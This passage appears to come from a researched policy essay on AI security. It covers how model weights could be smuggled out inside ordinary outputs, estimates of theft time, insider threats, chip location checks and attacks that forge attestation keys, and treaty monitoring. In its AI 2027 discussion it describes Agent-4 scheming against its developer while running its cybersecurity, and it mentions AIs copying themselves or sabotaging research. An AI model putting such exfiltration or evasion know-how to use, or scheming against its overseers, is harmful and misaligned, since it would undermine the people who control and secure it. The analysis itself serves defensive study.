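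Brown and colleagues worked out what this does to the time a theft takes. They imagined an attacker who has already broken into the servers and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers to accounts that he controls. The number of days he needs is

*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction that remains after compression, *E* the number of bits each account receives per day, *N* the number of accounts, and *s* the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assumed a 3.6-terabyte model roughly like GPT-4, and at most 200,000 accounts and a tenth of each answer. At those maximum values, the formula gives:

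| What each account receives per day | Whole file | Compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The evidence that a thief can compress a model this far is weaker than the table suggests. The team compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) by what they counted as sixteenfold, and its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. On a model with 7 billion parameters, weaker compression lowered the score from 70.5 to 48.5 percent, although they also gave that model much less repair training. They reported that a 160-fold reduction might be possible for a model with 70 billion parameters, but they checked only how closely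 the restored numbers matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. These results don't establish that a thief could shrink a leading model to a thirty-second of its size and keep the abilities that made it worth stealing. The type of product matters at least as much as compression. A company that sends its customers voice and video from the same servers that hold the weights has given up most of the protection that a large file offers.

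Defenders also have ways to counter hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether the model would really have produced a given answer, which makes smuggled data stand out. They tested it on models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and reported little overhead. Rinberg also wrote that Anthropic has already adopted upload limits. Brown and colleagues tried three other defenses. Retraining a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 percent harder to shrink. Regularly scrambling the order of the weights would confuse a thief who collects them in pieces, but the thief can undo much of the scrambling mathematically. They preferred a hidden watermark, which adds little overhead and survives further training. It shows where and when a stolen copy was taken, but doesn't prevent the theft.

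An upload limit would be a poor defense for one of the smaller models in *AI 2027*. In July 2027 OpenBrain publicly releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3. The government believes that if terrorists got its weights, there would be a significant chance that they could destroy civilization. A model with millions of customers has to send out a lot of text, and Redwood Research warned that upload limits would work less well for such models than for a company's strongest one. The scenario's distinction is therefore best supported for Agent-3, which OpenBrain keeps in-house, and weakest for Agent-3-mini.

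### People inside

An upload limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Brown and colleagues left such insiders out of their model, and Redwood Research's 25 percent figure applied only if attackers did not get past the building's physical security. The post suggested a data center with a single entrance, thick concrete walls and thorough searches of everyone who leaves. Staff would work in groups of five and watch one another.

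Dean assumed that in December 2024 around 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with its weights, and he rated such companies SL2 partly for that reason. In his forecast, the number of OpenBrain employees with access to its most valuable recent techniques falls from 2,000 at the end of 2026 to 100 a year later, and the number of spies among them falls from 20 to none. AI makes this possible because a company whose models do the research needs fewer researchers. Progress in AI can therefore help defenders reduce the risk from insiders, which upload limits don't address.

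Zero spies is optimistic, however. Dean's workshop participants gave a 51 percent chance that a group of 200 top researchers on an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government had chosen the researchers to avoid this. If each person is equally likely to be compromised, independently of the others, the chance for a group of 100 would still be about 30 percent. One compromised researcher would not necessarily be able to steal a model, since a company can require two people for every sensitive action, but in the story one insider is enough for the company to lose Agent-2.

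### Stolen ideas

Upload limits don't protect techniques. Dean considers a company's algorithmic secrets well protected if a thief can get no more than one kilobyte of the ten most important kilobytes from the past month. He wrote that stealing these secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his own figures (one kilobyte a month against two terabytes) imply a factor of two billion. A connection limited to 10 megabits a second can send a kilobyte in less than a thousandth of a second, and an employee can memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal techniques, compared with RAND's 38 for weights, and proposed a separate scale of five security levels for techniques.

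In the AI 2027 scenario, China has stolen the techniques and Agent-2's weights, but not Agent-3's, and in August 2027 it is two months behind. It has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20 percent. Once a rival has that many chips and knows the techniques, keeping the newest weights secret delays it by months. Russia also steals techniques regularly but gains little, since it has no major AI project to use them in. Keeping weights secret matters most against attackers who could not train such a model themselves, such as terrorists and most governments. The case for securing weights is much harder to make if the goal is to stay years ahead of China than if it is to keep them from terrorists.

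### Using the model without taking it

An attacker may not need to steal the weights. He could break into the data center and run the model there for his own purposes, without the developer's monitoring. Redwood Research acknowledged this possibility and judged it probably much less bad than losing the weights, but still able to cause huge problems. The developer can end the intrusion by finding the attacker and cutting off his access, whereas it can't get copied weights back. Until then, an upload limit hardly hinders him. A connection of 10 megabits a second can carry 36 million pages of text a day, far more than anyone needs to receive a working cyberattack or the results of a year's research.

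The same holds for an AI that acts against its developer. Dean's highest figure, an 80 percent chance by December 2027, is for partial subversion, which requires no copying out of the company. In the story, Agent-4 is already scheming against OpenBrain in September, and it does not try to escape. It has little reason to, since OpenBrain relies on it more each month and is about to let it design its successor. OpenBrain has also put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity, because no human is as good at hacking and the company fears China. This measure, meant to protect the weights from a foreign state, entrusts them to an attacker that upload limits were never designed to stop. Securing the weights therefore does much less to prevent loss of control than to prevent theft.

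### Building the highest security level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force, is stricter than RAND's version of SL5, which still let customers connect to the model. The draft allows no outside connections. Within the closed network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only software that the company has tested and approved. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so that the weights stay in even if nobody notices an attempt to steal them. The Task Force wrote that this depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that the company must find other controls where it isn't.

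The Task Force mainly has in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and uses its best model internally, like OpenBrain with Agent-3. Such a company could keep the model's reasoning inside the enclave, or let the strongest model send out only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. It might have to give up training one model across several sites, because any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives. An insider could steal those drives when they leave the building, but would also need the keys.

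Several parts of the security needed to protect model weights are missing. The Task Force noted that some Nvidia chips rely on the computer around them to keep the model's memory private, and that commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. It did not know whether private companies can vet their employees well enough without government help. It also considered reliably detecting malicious material in training data an unsolved research problem.

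Anyone who expects superhuman hacking in 2027 has reason to doubt that SL5 will be ready in time. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by one of its leaders, gave the aim as three years, or ideally less. Dean's scenario needs SL5 by December 2027. His workshop participants put the chance that Stargate, OpenAI's data center project, or a cluster of similar size would meet the standard before 2028 at 41.5 percent. In the earlier poll, 15 of 27 respondents doubted that even a government budget of more than $100 billion could achieve SL5 in under six months. If the Task Force's dates and Dean's hacking forecast are both right, superhuman hacking will arrive a year or more before SL5 is ready.

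In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposed a national effort to close that gap. Nevo also expects AI to make less well-funded attackers more capable. The two views are compatible, but together they make the security levels harder to interpret, because RAND measured attackers in people, time and money. If AI lets ten criminals do what once took a hundred intelligence officers, a company that changed nothing could drop from SL3 to SL2 without knowing it. The requirements for SL5 would shift too, because the strongest states will also use AI, so a plan to reach it by 2028 has to account for what attackers will be able to do in 2028.

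The Task Force treats an AI that tries to copy itself or sabotage research as a kind of insider threat. It expects many of the defenses against states to help, but its first draft leaves measures specific to this attacker for later versions.

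## If AI can hack almost anything, can chips be tracked and a treaty monitored?

A company that guards its model weights owns the building, the network and the locks, and a thief has to get in from outside. A government that tracks chips usually has to check computers that someone else owns, and the owner can open the case, replace the software and take as long as they like. But some physical facts help the government, because nobody can copy a chip over a network, and large numbers of chips take up space and use electricity. Whether a tracking method could survive superhuman hackers depends on how much it relies on the owner's machines and how much on physical facts like these.

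### Records, inspectors and satellites

The simplest way to track chips is through sales records. The manufacturer notes who bought each chip, the exporter gets a licence if the law requires one, and inspectors may later visit the buyer to check that the chips are still there. Smugglers evade these checks without hacking. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a company in Malaysia or another third country typically imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then vanishes. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China through Southeast Asian ports within three months.

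Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quoted him as saying the leak was somewhere among "our customers’ customers’ customer". Nvidia had stopped selling to the Singapore company Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but an owner who refuses inspections draws attention, and hacking skill doesn't prevent that.

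Informants are another source of information that hackers can't easily corrupt. A bill described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* would give whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines resulting from their information. The office of its sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, counted at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. Operations of that size involve many people, any of whom might report the smuggling for a share of the fines.

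Satellite images and electricity records can reveal large data centers. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit, needs about 1.3 kilowatts, counting its share of the server. A hall with 100,000 of them needs about 130 megawatts, plus cooling, and its power lines are hard to hide. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, as much as eight or ten electric kettles, which no satellite will detect. Images also don't show what is inside a building, so they are mostly useful for choosing where to inspect.

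### Finding a chip by the speed of light

*Chip Wall* (Shao 2026), a note in a New York University law journal, sorts the technical methods for locating a chip into three groups. In asset-reported methods, the chip or its computer reports its own location, for example from satellite navigation, but the owner can feed it false signals or change the report. Topology-based methods infer the location from the network equipment that the chip's messages pass through, but the owner can route the messages through another country. Delay-based methods use the time a message takes, which is much harder to fake.

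A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back. The signature proves which chip replied. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't prepare answers in advance. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than

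*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometers per second. The division by two is there because the signal has to go both ways. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, the limit is 300,000 × 0.010 / 2, or 1,500 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables seldom run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. The chip is therefore probably well within 1,000 kilometers, but only the 1,500 is certain.

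| Round trip | Farthest the chip can be | Farthest in a straight fiber |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

Suppose an exporter says that a chip is in Malaysia, and the landmark server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 17 milliseconds to get there and back. If the chip's reply arrives in 10, the chip is not in Shenzhen. A landmark in Hanoi would be less useful because the Chinese border is less than 200 kilometers away, so the chip would have to reply within about a millisecond to prove that it had not crossed the border.

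The owner can make a chip in Malaysia seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but he can't make a chip in Shenzhen seem nearer, because he can't speed its reply up. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, since the network may have been busy, so the server can send a hundred numbers and keep the fastest reply. If none is fast enough, an inspector has a reason to visit.

#### Copying the chip's secret key

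Suppose the owner extracts the chip's secret key, puts it on an ordinary computer in an office in Kuala Lumpur, and ships the chip to Shenzhen. The server in Singapore sends its random number, the office computer signs it, and the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds. The measurement correctly shows that something holding the key is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore, but the chip isn't. Without the key, the office computer would have to forward the number to Shenzhen, and the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds. The proof of location therefore depends on how well the key is protected.

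Each chip has its own key, so a smuggler has to extract a key from every chip, and Transformer reported that a shipment can contain 10,000 chips. That helps only if extraction is expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each, so extracting a key for $1,000 would add about 3 percent to the smuggler's costs.

### Chips that vouch for themselves

Remote attestation uses the same kind of key to show what software a chip is running. The chip measures the software, signs the result and sends it to a checker, who compares it with a list of approved software. In principle, a treaty inspector could use this to tell, without visiting, whether a data center was training a new model or only running an old one.

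Attestation on ordinary server processors relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it. In October 2025 academic researchers published three attacks on such environments. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets the attacker watch or redirect what passes through.

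| Attack | Researchers | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, University of Birmingham and others | About $50 | Got past the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors that use the older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and others | Under $1,000 | Did the same on newer machines with DDR5 memory, and forged attestations for Intel and AMD systems |

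WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a weakness in how the processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker who watches long enough can recognize repeated values and use them to work out the key. TEE.fail also used its forged attestations to make an Nvidia system appear to be running in protected mode when it wasn't.

All three attacks need physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from what their products defend against, which is reasonable if the attacker is an outsider trying to read a cloud customer's data. In chip tracking, the suspect is the owner, who has both from the day the chips are delivered.

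The attacks took keys from the main processors beside the Nvidia AI chip and do not show that anyone can copy the key inside the chip itself. The best AI chips have their memory in the same package, where this kind of interposer doesn't fit. Locating a chip by signal delay may therefore be more secure than attesting a whole server. Still, university teams with less than $1,000 of equipment defeated designs that large companies were selling as protection against the machine's owner, and a state laboratory could spend a million times as much on attacking the AI chip.

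#### Licences that expire

A periodic licence would let a government stop a chip as well as find it. The chip holds a public key belonging to the licensing office. Every few months the office signs a message that permits that particular chip to run for a certain time or amount of computing, and the chip checks the signature. If no new licence comes, the chip slows down or stops, so a smuggled chip would become useless even if nobody knew where it was.

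A cheater can alter the chip so that it skips the check, or steal the office's signing key and license whatever he likes. Nvidia's history suggests that the chip is vulnerable. In 2021 the company sold graphics cards that deliberately ran slowly when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks it accidentally published software that removed the limit on one model, and by May 2022 the makers of mining software had bypassed it on most of the others. They were only trying to make money from cards that cost a few hundred dollars. But Nvidia was protecting a sales policy, and it might try harder for national security.

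The office can protect its signing key better by keeping it on a machine with no network connection and sending out licences in batches. Hackers can't reach that machine from outside, but a bribed employee can still get to it.

### What a superhuman hacker would change

Superhuman hacking would affect these methods very unequally:

| Method | What a cheater has to beat | How much an AI hacker would help |
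|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Databases and paperwork | Somewhat, though false papers already work |
| Location that the chip reports | Software under his own control | Hardly, since he can already change it |
| Location by signal delay | A secret key in hardware that he owns; the speed of light | Much, if it found a flaw that released the key; otherwise little |
| Remote attestation | Software and a secret key, both in his hands | Much, though a laboratory can do without it |
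| Periodic licences | A check inside his own chip, or the issuer's signing key | Much |
| Satellite images and electricity use | The size and power needs of buildings | Not with the facts, perhaps with the data |
| Inspectors who count chips | The presence of chips in a room | Hardly |

Even the physical methods rely on computers at some point. A hacker who can't hide a data center might still delete it from a photograph on an analyst's screen. Governments can guard against this by checking the same site with other methods, and those that distrust one another can check separately, each with its own satellites and staff. To fool them all, the hacker would have to alter several independent records in the same way, and any of the governments could still send someone to the site.

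An author may therefore believe that AI will soon break almost any software and still expect governments to find large data centers, because a data center needs electricity however insecure its software is. This reasoning doesn't support a plan that relies on chips to report on themselves. That plan needs evidence that hardware can resist tampering by its owner, and the evidence from 2025 suggests that hardware can't.

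### Chip-location law at the end of 2026

Congress had not passed a chip-location law by early December 2026. Members of both parties introduced the main proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the first version required location verification to begin within 180 days and then called for a study of further measures. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a lighter version 42–0 in March 2026. That version does not force companies to build tracking or remote shutdown into their chips, and it lets the Commerce secretary waive some of the rules. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Sworn statements are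 the easiest of these for a smuggler to fake.

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill already contained the act in November (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an AI safety advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass at up to 65 percent.

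The executive branch and Nvidia have acted in the meantime. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere in the world that provide more than a certain amount of computing to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

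Industry has given conflicting answers on whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could of course do it. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed his account from MIT Technology Review. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, pointed to working prototypes on H100 chips. A prototype shows that the delay method works when the owner cooperates, but not whether it would withstand an owner who had six months and a laboratory to defeat it.

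#### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

Nvidia has objected much more firmly to any function that could turn its chips off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. China's internet regulator had just summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip contained anything of the kind, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object.

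The objection is serious, especially for anyone who expects superhuman hackers. An attacker who took over the system that issues licences could forge them for smuggled chips, or withhold them from everyone and shut down data centers that hospitals and banks rely on. Anyone who argues that AI will be able to break into any network, but wants every advanced chip to depend on one licensing service, has to explain why that service would be an exception. An offline signing key and licences that last several months would partly answer the objection, because they would leave time for repairs after a sudden attack. A location check is less risky, because a hacker who takes over a landmark server can produce false records but can't switch anything off.

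The Chip Security Act would let officials locate chips but not disable them. Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he told Reuters that he wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up, and Infobae reported that he would introduce a licence-to-run bill in 2027.

Tracking can also conflict with weight security. A data center that follows the draft SL5 standard has no outside connections, so its chips can't answer a landmark server on the internet. The bill's supporters have recognized this problem, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund noted that on-site audits could cover offline data centers. But each auditor who enters adds to the risk that an insider steals the weights.

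Enforcing an export law requires showing only that certain American chips are not in China. A treaty between the United States and China would require accounting for the chips in both countries, including Huawei's, which hold no key that an American landmark server could check.

### A monitored halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, argued in a 2025 book that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction. They argued that no safeguard would hold against it, because it would be better than people at finding ways around safeguards. MIRI nevertheless proposes a treaty that depends on safeguards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts an agreement under which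 the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI development, possibly for decades, and check that nobody cheats.

The draft would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips using supply records, power use, informants and surprise inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition developed tamper-resistant mechanisms that might later reduce the need for visits.

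These numbers determine how much cheating the monitors can miss. An H100 running at half its top speed in a low-precision format performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The table shows how long hidden chips would take to complete a run at the ban's threshold and one a thousand times larger.

| Hidden H100s | Power for the servers | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time for 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
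|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,600 | 2 megawatts | 1 week | 20 years |
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 3 hours | 4 months |

Monitors would probably miss a site with 1,600 chips, which needs no more electricity than a modest factory and could pass the banned threshold in a week. This would break the treaty but wouldn't be especially dangerous, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold for this reason, and the safety margin it creates is the strongest part of the design. A cheater who wants something far beyond today's models needs a large site, a long time or both, and each increases the risk of discovery. If monitors had an even chance each year of finding a site with 10,000 chips, it would have an 11 percent chance of lasting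 the 3.2 years. The treaty, like upload limits on model weights, protects by slowing cheaters down.

The margin shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls threefold every year. After five years a cheater would need 1/243 as much, and the 16-chip limit would no longer mean much. Their draft therefore also bans research into more efficient methods. Chips can't be used to verify that ban, so the monitors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use spies. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how to check on them. The leaks of techniques that trouble companies would help here, since a government that can't prevent them can't easily hide a banned research program.

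Scher and colleagues place little trust in self-reporting chips. They judged remote attestation to be at an early stage and thought owners could probably get round it if nobody knew where the chips were, for example by not updating the chips' software. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposed an international agency that would receive reports of computing use directly from the hardware. His plan is cheaper and less intrusive, but it depends on the state that owns the hardware being unable to falsify its reports. On-site inspectors would improve the prospects of both plans because they could look for interposers and other signs of tampering.

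### Must the monitoring hold against superintelligence?

MIRI answers the charge of contradiction by arguing that the monitoring doesn't have to withstand a superintelligence, because its purpose is to prevent one from being built. Until one exists, the monitors face only governments and companies. This works only if the halt comes in time, and Scher and colleagues write that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". The claim that AI could hack almost anything is about a superintelligence, and the claim that monitoring can work is about the weaker attackers that precede it, so the two claims cover different attacks.

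Daniel Kokotajlo made a broader claim in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He was answering Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, who hoped that better defensive technology would make the world safe. Kokotajlo wanted international coordination to regulate advanced AI, and thought it was reasonably likely to work even if offense generally beats defense, as he believes it does for AI. He didn't explain there how it would work, but he pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armor. If a treaty works the same way, it only needs to find and punish violators, and strong offense might even help, since a government could hack a rival's secret project to expose it.

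That argument is consistent, but hacking provides poor evidence for enforcing a treaty. If attackers can break into anything, they can also plant false records, and an accused government will say that someone has. Third countries would want an inspector to check in person. A government that can get into a rival's project to monitor it can also steal its weights, which would spread the technology that the treaty was meant to contain. If a project is months from success, punishment has to go beyond sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention disrupting the project, which raises the problems of mutual sabotage.

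#### Testing the date against today's models

The dating defense assumes that the monitors' opponents have no dangerous AI to help them. That assumption was easier to defend in 2025. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. Astra is not a superintelligence, but a government with such a model could use it to look for flaws in the treaty's software. If a halt began now, the main signatories would keep models of this kind for as long as it lasted, so the monitoring has to withstand these models as well as human hackers.

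But the halt would also help the defenders. Nobody could train better models, so the attackers would stop improving, while the defenders could go on finding and fixing flaws with the models they have. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this eventually favors the defender, provided that nobody keeps adding new flaws. That condition is more realistic for software that checks treaty compliance, which could be small and change rarely, than for most of the world's software. The physical checks don't depend on the defenders' advantage in software. The parts most at risk are the tamper-resistant chip mechanisms that are supposed to replace inspectors later, because a state could attack them in its own laboratories, with AI assistance, for decades.

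Scher and colleagues recognized a second problem. If somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, the treaty must control running models as well as training them, and they admitted that this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The treaty lets anyone keep sixteen H100s at home, which have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total. A 3.6-terabyte model like the one Brown and colleagues imagined would fit on them, because compressing it by the factor of four that companies already use would shrink it to 0.9 terabytes.

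Whether 2026 models count as dangerous in this sense is debatable. A model that can break into badly defended companies could do great damage, but that is different from the extinction MIRI fears. The dating defense still works for superintelligence, because nobody has built it. It probably no longer works for AI-assisted hacking, so a treaty signed today would depend partly on whether developers have kept the weights of their strongest hacking models secret. A small group running stolen weights on 16 chips would violate no training limit, and satellites and inspectors would have little chance of finding it.

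The defense also requires the monitoring to be ready in time. Scher and colleagues cited median forecasts of 2028 to 2033 for AI that can automate AI research, and want the halt to begin before then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, lists mechanisms whose development must start early for them to be useful later, and says that making them resistant to highly capable AI adversaries "may be very difficult". Inspectors and satellites could be used sooner than new chips, but Scher and colleagues saw no political will for the agreement when they wrote it.

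Even a successful halt could end abruptly. The draft lets existing chips keep running today's models, so a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centers. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run a thousand times over the limit in four months. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that destroying the chips and their supply chain might extend that time to a decade or more, but chose the milder version to make agreement easier. The other signatories would know about the breach at once and have those four months to stop it.

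## Can a state count on sabotaging rivals and still keep AI from terrorists?

MIRI's draft treaty treats sabotage as a last resort against cheaters. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, base a plan for peace on it. They expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable any AI project that alarms them. They also want governments to keep AI chips and model weights away from terrorists. The plan works only if determined attackers can get at AI projects but can't copy the weights.

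### Deterrence by sabotage

If a rival were about to build superintelligence, a state would fear that the rival might use it to invent weapons that cancel everyone else's nuclear deterrent, or might lose control of it and endanger the whole world. Because either outcome threatens other states' survival, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect those states to act before the project succeeds. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD). A state under MAIM disables the threatening project in advance, rather than retaliating after a nuclear attack as it would under MAD. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

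A state would have an escalation ladder of possible responses:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil a training run.
3. Open cyberattacks, for example on a data center's cooling or power supply.
4. Missile strikes or other physical attacks on data centers.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

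Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They wanted governments to agree in advance on the order of the steps, so that nobody mistakes a small attack for the start of a war. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers.

The plan depends on today's AI projects being easy targets. Hendrycks and Khoja noted that leading data centers give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They judged security at most AI labs so lax that the labs' information is "robustly accessible to well-resourced nations". A developer could protect itself against all this, but doing so would slow its research.

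The counterterrorism half of the plan resembles existing controls on the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track chips, partly with location functions like those already discussed, and developers would protect their models' weights.

### Above terrorists, below superpowers

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang address this difficulty by treating superpowers and terrorists differently. They consider security against superpowers implausible, and call reaching SL5 "a remarkably daunting task". They recommend concentrating on keeping out terrorists and insiders, and think SL3 or SL4 would be enough for that. A rival superpower could still get in, which suits their plan because it keeps every project open to sabotage.

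This removes the contradiction as long as three quantities stay in order. If *T* is the skill of the best terrorist group, *P* the skill of a rival superpower and *S* the skill needed to defeat the developer's security, the plan requires

*T* < *S* < *P*

RAND's budgets give a rough idea of the range of security that would stop terrorists but not a superpower. Suppose a terrorist group can afford an OC3 operation, at $1 million, and a superpower an OC5 operation, at $1 billion. The developer's security should then cost an attacker between those amounts to defeat. Nobody can measure that cost precisely, so suppose the developer's estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. To be safe, the developer has to aim for between $10 million and $100 million, at least ten times above the terrorists' budget and at least ten times below the superpower's.

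AI changes what a given budget can buy, so the table rates the operations each attacker could carry out by what they would have cost in 2024.

| Effect of AI | Terrorists | Superpower | Superpower's advantage | Suitable security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $1 billion | 1,000 times | $10 million to $100 million |
| Both become 10 times as effective | $10 million | $10 billion | 1,000 times | $100 million to $1 billion |
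| Terrorists 100 times, superpower 10 times | $100 million | $10 billion | 100 times | Exactly $1 billion |
| Terrorists 10,000 times, superpower 10 times | $10 billion | $10 billion | None | None |

If AI helps everyone equally, the range moves up but stays just as wide. The developer has to improve its security tenfold, which may be expensive, but it can use AI to do so, and the plan still works. If AI helps weak attackers most, the range disappears long before terrorists catch up with the superpower. In the third row, the superpower is still a hundred times more capable than the terrorists, but the developer would have to set its security at exactly one level.

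The figures are invented, and the real gap may be wider than a thousandfold, since budgets understate what states can do. But a superpower already employs thousands of skilled hackers, so an AI that hacks like an expert adds less to its abilities than to those of ten amateurs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves warn that AI may give individuals the attack skills that only states have had. If that happened in full, *T* would be close to *P*, and no level of security would stop the individuals while letting the superpower in.

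They could reply that the warning describes what happens if the most capable AI systems spread, and that their plan exists to prevent this. As long as the weights are secure, terrorists can't use those systems to help steal them. This reply is as consistent as MIRI's similar argument that a treaty's monitors never have to face a superintelligence, but it is fragile because one failure makes the next more likely. A group that obtained a leading model in 2027 could use it to attack whoever holds the leading model of 2028. Terrorists might not even need to steal a model, since a developer in another country could publish the weights of a comparable one, as DeepSeek did with R1. Security at the leading American companies would not prevent that.

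#### Skills that money buys, and skills it doesn't

The gap between terrorists and superpowers depends on the method of attack, which a single ranking of attackers hides. RAND's experts thought a criminal syndicate was almost as likely as a state agency to exploit a zero-day or bribe someone at a poorly protected company, but that only states had any real chance at an armed break-in. Good security would probably widen the gap for software attacks. Still, AI is most likely to help a small group with software attacks, where the group was already closest to a state.

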